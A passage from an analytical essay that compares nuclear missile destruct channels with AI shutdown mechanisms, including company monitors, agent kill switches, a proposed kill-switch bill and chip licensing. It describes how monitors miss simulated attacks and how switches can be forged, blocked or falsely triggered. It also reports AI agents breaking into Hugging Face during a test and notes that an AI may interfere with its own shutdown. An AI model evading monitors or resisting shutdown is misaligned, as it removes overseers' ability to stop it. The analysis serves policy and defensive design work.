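Guessing barely affects this comparison. With S at 1 in 43 million, the right side is about 0.002 deaths. Better cryptography can reduce that further, but the decision depends on whether the chance of theft is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and cryptography can't be used to determine which. The chance of an unauthorized launch matters as much and is just as hard to measure. If it is 1 in 10,000, the left side falls to 80 and the channel is no longer worth fitting, even with the lower chance of theft.

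The inequality also makes the channel look better than it is by treating war and theft as independent. An enemy who held the codes would have less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to attack. If having the codes raised the chance of war from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the right side would be 1,000 even with S at 1 in 1,000.

This helps to explain McGeorge Bundy's remark to Frankel that a president would want to hear of "no risk". When the whole deterrent could be lost, a small chance of theft can outweigh a real gain in safety. Taken literally, though, the demand for no risk means that no amount of harm averted could justify the channel. Frankel offered the disable code as a way to assure a president that there was no risk.

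### What better encryption leaves open

Allen and Levin argue that technology has strengthened the case since Frankel wrote. They propose a one-way radio link, so the missile would receive orders but transmit nothing. They think a GPS-like signal of about 50 bits per second would be more than enough. They would protect the orders with symmetric cryptography, in which sender and receiver share a secret key, and program the codes immediately before launch. An enemy who had seen the digital design would still not know the key.

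At this data rate, one missile could receive a 32-bit code in under a second, but a single channel would be too slow for a mistaken launch of the whole force. Sending 400 separate codes six times each, as Frankel's margin for error requires, would take almost 26 minutes on one such channel, about as long as the missiles coast. Several channels, or the much faster satellite links that Allen and Levin also mention, would solve this.

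Setting the codes just before launch improves security against spies, because a code copied last month would be useless. But it works best for a launch that the president ordered. Nobody would set a code before an accidental launch, and in an unauthorized one the conspirators would set it themselves. For those launches, the missile would need a code already in place, or would have to create one and send it to the destruct center automatically. Allen and Levin do not explain which they intend. A one-way link also cannot confirm that an order arrived, so the controllers would have to look for the result from outside. The controllers would not see any result if the order only disarmed the warhead, which is an option Allen and Levin allow.

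Allen and Levin state their largest assumption, which is that nobody has tampered with the missile's microelectronics. They point out that Sandia National Laboratories, the main domestic source of such parts for nuclear weapons, has strong physical protection. Borja (2019) gives reasons to doubt this assumption in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, a study of the ICBM force's computer security. Even a country that makes its own chips probably uses parts or machinery from elsewhere, and a hidden feature built into a chip is almost impossible to detect. Such a feature in the destruct receiver could respond to a signal of the enemy's choosing without requiring the code, and it could also ignore the disable code. Every missile would probably use the same receiver, so splitting the codes among sites would not limit the damage.

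Other parts of the system have already had problems. Borja describes a 2018 report in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Air Force had not followed some procedures against supply-chain tampering in two programs, one for early-warning satellites and one for terminals that carry nuclear orders. A destruct system would need both kinds of equipment, to detect the launch and to send the order. In 2015 tests of the terminals, some emergency messages arrived corrupted or not at all. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that testers had taken control of new weapon systems with fairly simple tools, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. The report did not name the systems, but the GAO confirmed that those it had studied included nuclear ones.

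Some failures involve no enemy. On 23 October 2010, five launch control centers in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles for just under an hour because a single circuit card was badly seated. Engineers had traced similar trouble to a loose card in 1998, but the Air Force had not carried out all their recommendations. During the outage, the missiles could still have accepted a launch order by radio from an aircraft, but the ground centers could not have sent their usual signal to block it. A destruct system that relied on regular contact with the silos to test receivers and change codes would be vulnerable to the same sort of fault.

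Borja's evidence is indirect. The details of missile security are secret, the study does not examine a destruct channel, and Borja does not claim that the weaknesses it lists would let an attacker retarget and launch a missile. The same weaknesses also apply to the radio link that can launch the missiles, since it too depends on chips, suppliers and staff. They do show that the modern encryption Allen and Levin trust would be only part of protecting a destruct channel, because an enemy who cannot break the code can still target the people who keep it or the factory that makes the receiver.

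Borja does support Allen and Levin on timing. Security costs least when engineers build it in during design, and some flaws cannot be completely fixed afterwards. In February 2026 GAO reported that the Air Force and its contractor had not finalized the software design of the Sentinel, the missile in which Allen and Levin want the capability. Engineers could still design in a destruct receiver, but the program was already replanning its software delivery schedule.

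## AI shutdown mechanisms as targets for attack

Engineers are still designing most AI kill switches, as they are the Sentinel. A few are already in use at AI companies and in business software, while others exist only as chip designs or as a bill in Congress. All of them give somebody the power to stop an AI system, and SAC's worry about missiles applies to them too, because somebody else might get hold of that power.

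### Switches at the company that runs the AI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the emergency procedure that followed. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the system finds a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

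Because any remaining doubt leads to a pause, a hesitant responder is less likely to block a legitimate stop. But the same rule makes it easier to trigger a false stop. An employee or intruder who could make harmless activity look dangerous might halt a training run because nobody could disprove the alarm in time. An insider could still block a real stop by wrongly clearing the alert.

The procedure also cannot stop behavior that the detectors miss. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested similar monitoring for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, by running 40 simulated attacks past the monitors ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors also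 read, does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI says its new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that judgment in hindsight. The company wants to eventually make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases, which would save up to half an hour but remove the people who might recognize a false alarm.

MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch to businesses that run AI agents. The agents reach language models through gateways called model proxies, and each agent identifies itself with a digital token. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a monitoring tool flags risky behavior and a person reviews it. If the reviewer quarantines the agent, the proxies reject its identity, which cuts it off from the models it depends on.

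An operator can stop one request, one agent or a customer's entire account. Someone who stole the login of an administrator with the right permissions could therefore trigger a large false shutdown, but a single restore command undoes it, and the log records whose login gave the order. A blocked shutdown seems more likely. MuleSoft advertises that a quarantine blocks the agent at every model proxy, but under its instructions administrators must apply the switch to each proxy separately, so any proxy they forget stays open. The block also works only if the agent's identity matches the blocked one character for character. Administrators can't quarantine agents they don't know about, and in a survey cited by MuleSoft, which has a product to sell, fewer than half of 306 security chiefs could identify every AI agent running in their organization.

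Okta's kill switch requires an administrator to disable three separate records by hand. ServiceNow's switch, described in *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, automatically disables an agent that activates too many times on the same records. An attacker would need administrator access to misuse Okta's switch, but might trigger ServiceNow's just by causing enough activations.

### An order from the government

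The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

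The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

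The bill has no clause on how a company should check that an order is genuine, or on who inside the company may operate the switch. A company that received a forged order would have strong reasons to obey it before checking it. The department would probably discover the forgery quickly, because the company must confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. But even a few hours of shutdown might be enough for the attacker.

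A legitimate order binds only the company, so it would not stop a copy of the system running on somebody else's computers. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach that preceded it, which began in such a test with a model OpenAI had not released.

Dawson (2026), in *License to Kill*, worries that the government itself might use the switch to silence dissent or punish political opponents. Better authentication would not prevent this, because the order would be genuine. Missile codes likewise cannot stop a mistaken launch that a president has ordered.

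### Chips that need permission to run

Some proposals would put the control in the chip, where it could work even if the owner refused to cooperate. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that AI chips in data centers should need an operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and a security module would block the chip if the licence ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which the chip might only slow down.

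CNAS wanted this mainly to enforce export controls. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that a weaker version, using the chip's built-in software, could be ready within a year. Nvidia's H100 already appeared to have the necessary security features.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for an off-switch built into AI chips. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a private key that only it holds and sends the result back as a licence. The block checks the signature with a matching public key,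 which need not be secret, and adds to its allowance of operations. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none are left.

A kill command works the other way round. The system runs until somebody sends an order to stop. The receiver checks that the order is genuine and then halts the system. Frankel's destruct code, MuleSoft's quarantine and an order under the AI Kill Switch Act all follow this pattern. The two designs fail in opposite ways:

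| Event | Kill command | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails or an attacker cuts it | The system keeps running | The system stops when its allowance runs out |
| Someone forges a message | A forged command stops the system | A forged licence keeps the system running |
| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can stop systems at will | The thief can keep forbidden systems running |
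| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can order a stop | The chips stop for good |

The Minuteman committee of 1961 preferred a silo switch that would no longer block a launch if its cable was cut. An operating licence, by contrast, stops a chip when no signal arrives. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip that is offline in an unknown location.

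With this choice, a network failure can also stop the chips, so Petrie suggests making licences last for days to give the authority time to restore contact. But longer licences also delay a legitimate stop. If licences last a week, an authority that refuses to renew them may have to wait a week for the chips to stop, which is far too slow for an AI agent in the middle of a break-in. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an attacker who could cut both the power and the network could keep the chips off without stealing any key, however much allowance the chips had left.

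### One key for a whole fleet

Petrie's chips are safer than Frankel's missiles in one respect. A missile would carry its own destruct code, which a spy could steal from it. A chip in Petrie's main design stores only the public key, not the private key an attacker would want, so taking the chip apart reveals nothing useful.

If a million chips accept licences signed with the same key, and that key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, there is a 1 percent chance of losing control of all million chips at once. Petrie suggests separate keys for separate batches. With 100 batches of 10,000 chips, and an independent 1 percent chance of theft for each key, the expected loss is still 10,000 chips. The chance of losing the whole fleet falls to practically zero, but the chance that a thief gets at least one key rises to about 63 percent. Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000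 or more chips, so losing even one batch would be serious. Separate keys also don't help if one office stores all 100 and a thief can take them together.

A thief who had the licence key could keep chips running but could not stop anyone's. If the million chips instead obeyed kill commands signed with one key, a thief who had that key could stop all of them, which is close to what SAC feared. Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence. As with Frankel's split codes, this makes theft harder but gives an attacker more places to interrupt a renewal.

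Recovering from a theft would be difficult because Petrie would build the public key permanently into the chip's circuits to prevent tampering. Nobody could replace the key either, so the thief's licences would keep working on those blocks for the life of the chip.

An attacker might also be able to forge a licence without stealing the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists forged licences as a major risk. The mathematics of digital signatures prevents forgery, but Petrie warns that quantum computers might be able to break the signature methods in common use. Newer US standards are designed to resist such attacks.

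Petrie's main design uses an older signature method called ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one, and its owner could then forge licences for every chip that relies on ECDSA alone. The manufacturer could not repair circuits already in the field. Petrie recommends mixing several signature methods in each chip, along with some blocks that use no cryptography. That looks like a basic requirement for circuits that nobody can change later.

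### Nvidia's objection

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator as claiming that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claim in an August blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

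NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also opposes adding such controls in the future. It calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because a foreign customer who thinks Washington can switch off a chip has good reason to buy a different one. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in a recent quarter selling less advanced chips in China. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Nvidia mostly attacks secret controls that work without the owner's knowledge. CNAS had already rejected secret back doors in its January 2024 proposal and argued for licences that the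 owner knows about.

Later that year CNAS (2024) argued that controls built into chips can be good or bad depending on their design. It cited the iPhone's security module, which blocks unauthorized software and deters theft, as a good example. But that module mainly protects the phone's owner, while an operating licence lets somebody else stop the chip against the owner's wishes. Nvidia draws much the same distinction, saying features such as "find my phone" are optional and controlled by the user.

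Petrie's design partly addresses the complaint about a single point of failure, since someone trying to run a chip without permission would have to defeat most of its thousands of security blocks. It is less reassuring about sabotage, because each block controls something essential, and an attacker who could make just a few of them stop working might ruin the chip's calculations. And if all the blocks depend on one authority for their licences, that authority is still a single point of failure.

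A 2025 version of the more modest Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would not require a kill switch, but the government would have to study whether to add further controls, which could include one (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*).

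The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. As of 4 December, it had not become law. Nvidia's industry group had called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

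### Emergency stops on railways

Railways provide real examples of how stop mechanisms can be attacked. In August 2023, unauthorized radio signals triggered the emergency stop on about 20 trains in northwestern Poland, the BBC reported. The trains halted safely and services resumed within hours. In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the radio link between the front and rear of American freight trains did not properly check who was sending commands. It said an attacker could use this same weakness either to bring a train to a sudden stop or to make its brakes fail.

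The Polish case shows that people do attack emergency stops when they can. Railways keep them anyway because needless stops cause delays, which are less serious than the deaths that could result if a train were unable to stop.

### How far the missile comparison goes

The comparison between missiles and AI kill switches is an inference. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares automatic AI shutdowns with stock market trading halts and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors, which are designed for a quick reset.

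Missile and AI shutdown systems face similar risks in protecting their secrets. If many missiles or chips share a key, stealing it does far more damage. Insiders are dangerous in both cases, because an employee who can sign licences or clear alarms does not need to break any code. Christopher Cooke, the Titan II officer, had that kind of access.

The missile comparison works less well for the harm a false trigger does, because operators can usually restart an AI service but cannot recover a destroyed missile. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The company reported great cost and delay from its new security measures, but it did not lose its models. The loss L in the earlier inequality is therefore much smaller, so a stop mechanism can be worth having even if the chance of a stolen key is fairly high. Operators can also rehearse a shutdown without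 losing the system, whereas a full rehearsal of command destruct destroys a missile. MuleSoft advises customers to practice stopping and restoring an agent that is not in real use.

These advantages shrink when people depend on the AI from minute to minute. If an enemy halted a fleet of autonomous drones during a battle, restarting them an hour later might not help. In critical infrastructure, a false trigger could cut off services that people need to stay alive. Gruetzemacher warns that even a justified shutdown of power or networks, ordered to contain an out-of-control AI, could do catastrophic damage. A missile cannot interfere with its own kill switch, but an AI system may, as Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out.

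The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the danger to infrastructure when writing the rules. One measure it lists is moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. If that backup had its own keys and operators, an attacker who stopped the main system would not automatically stop the backup.
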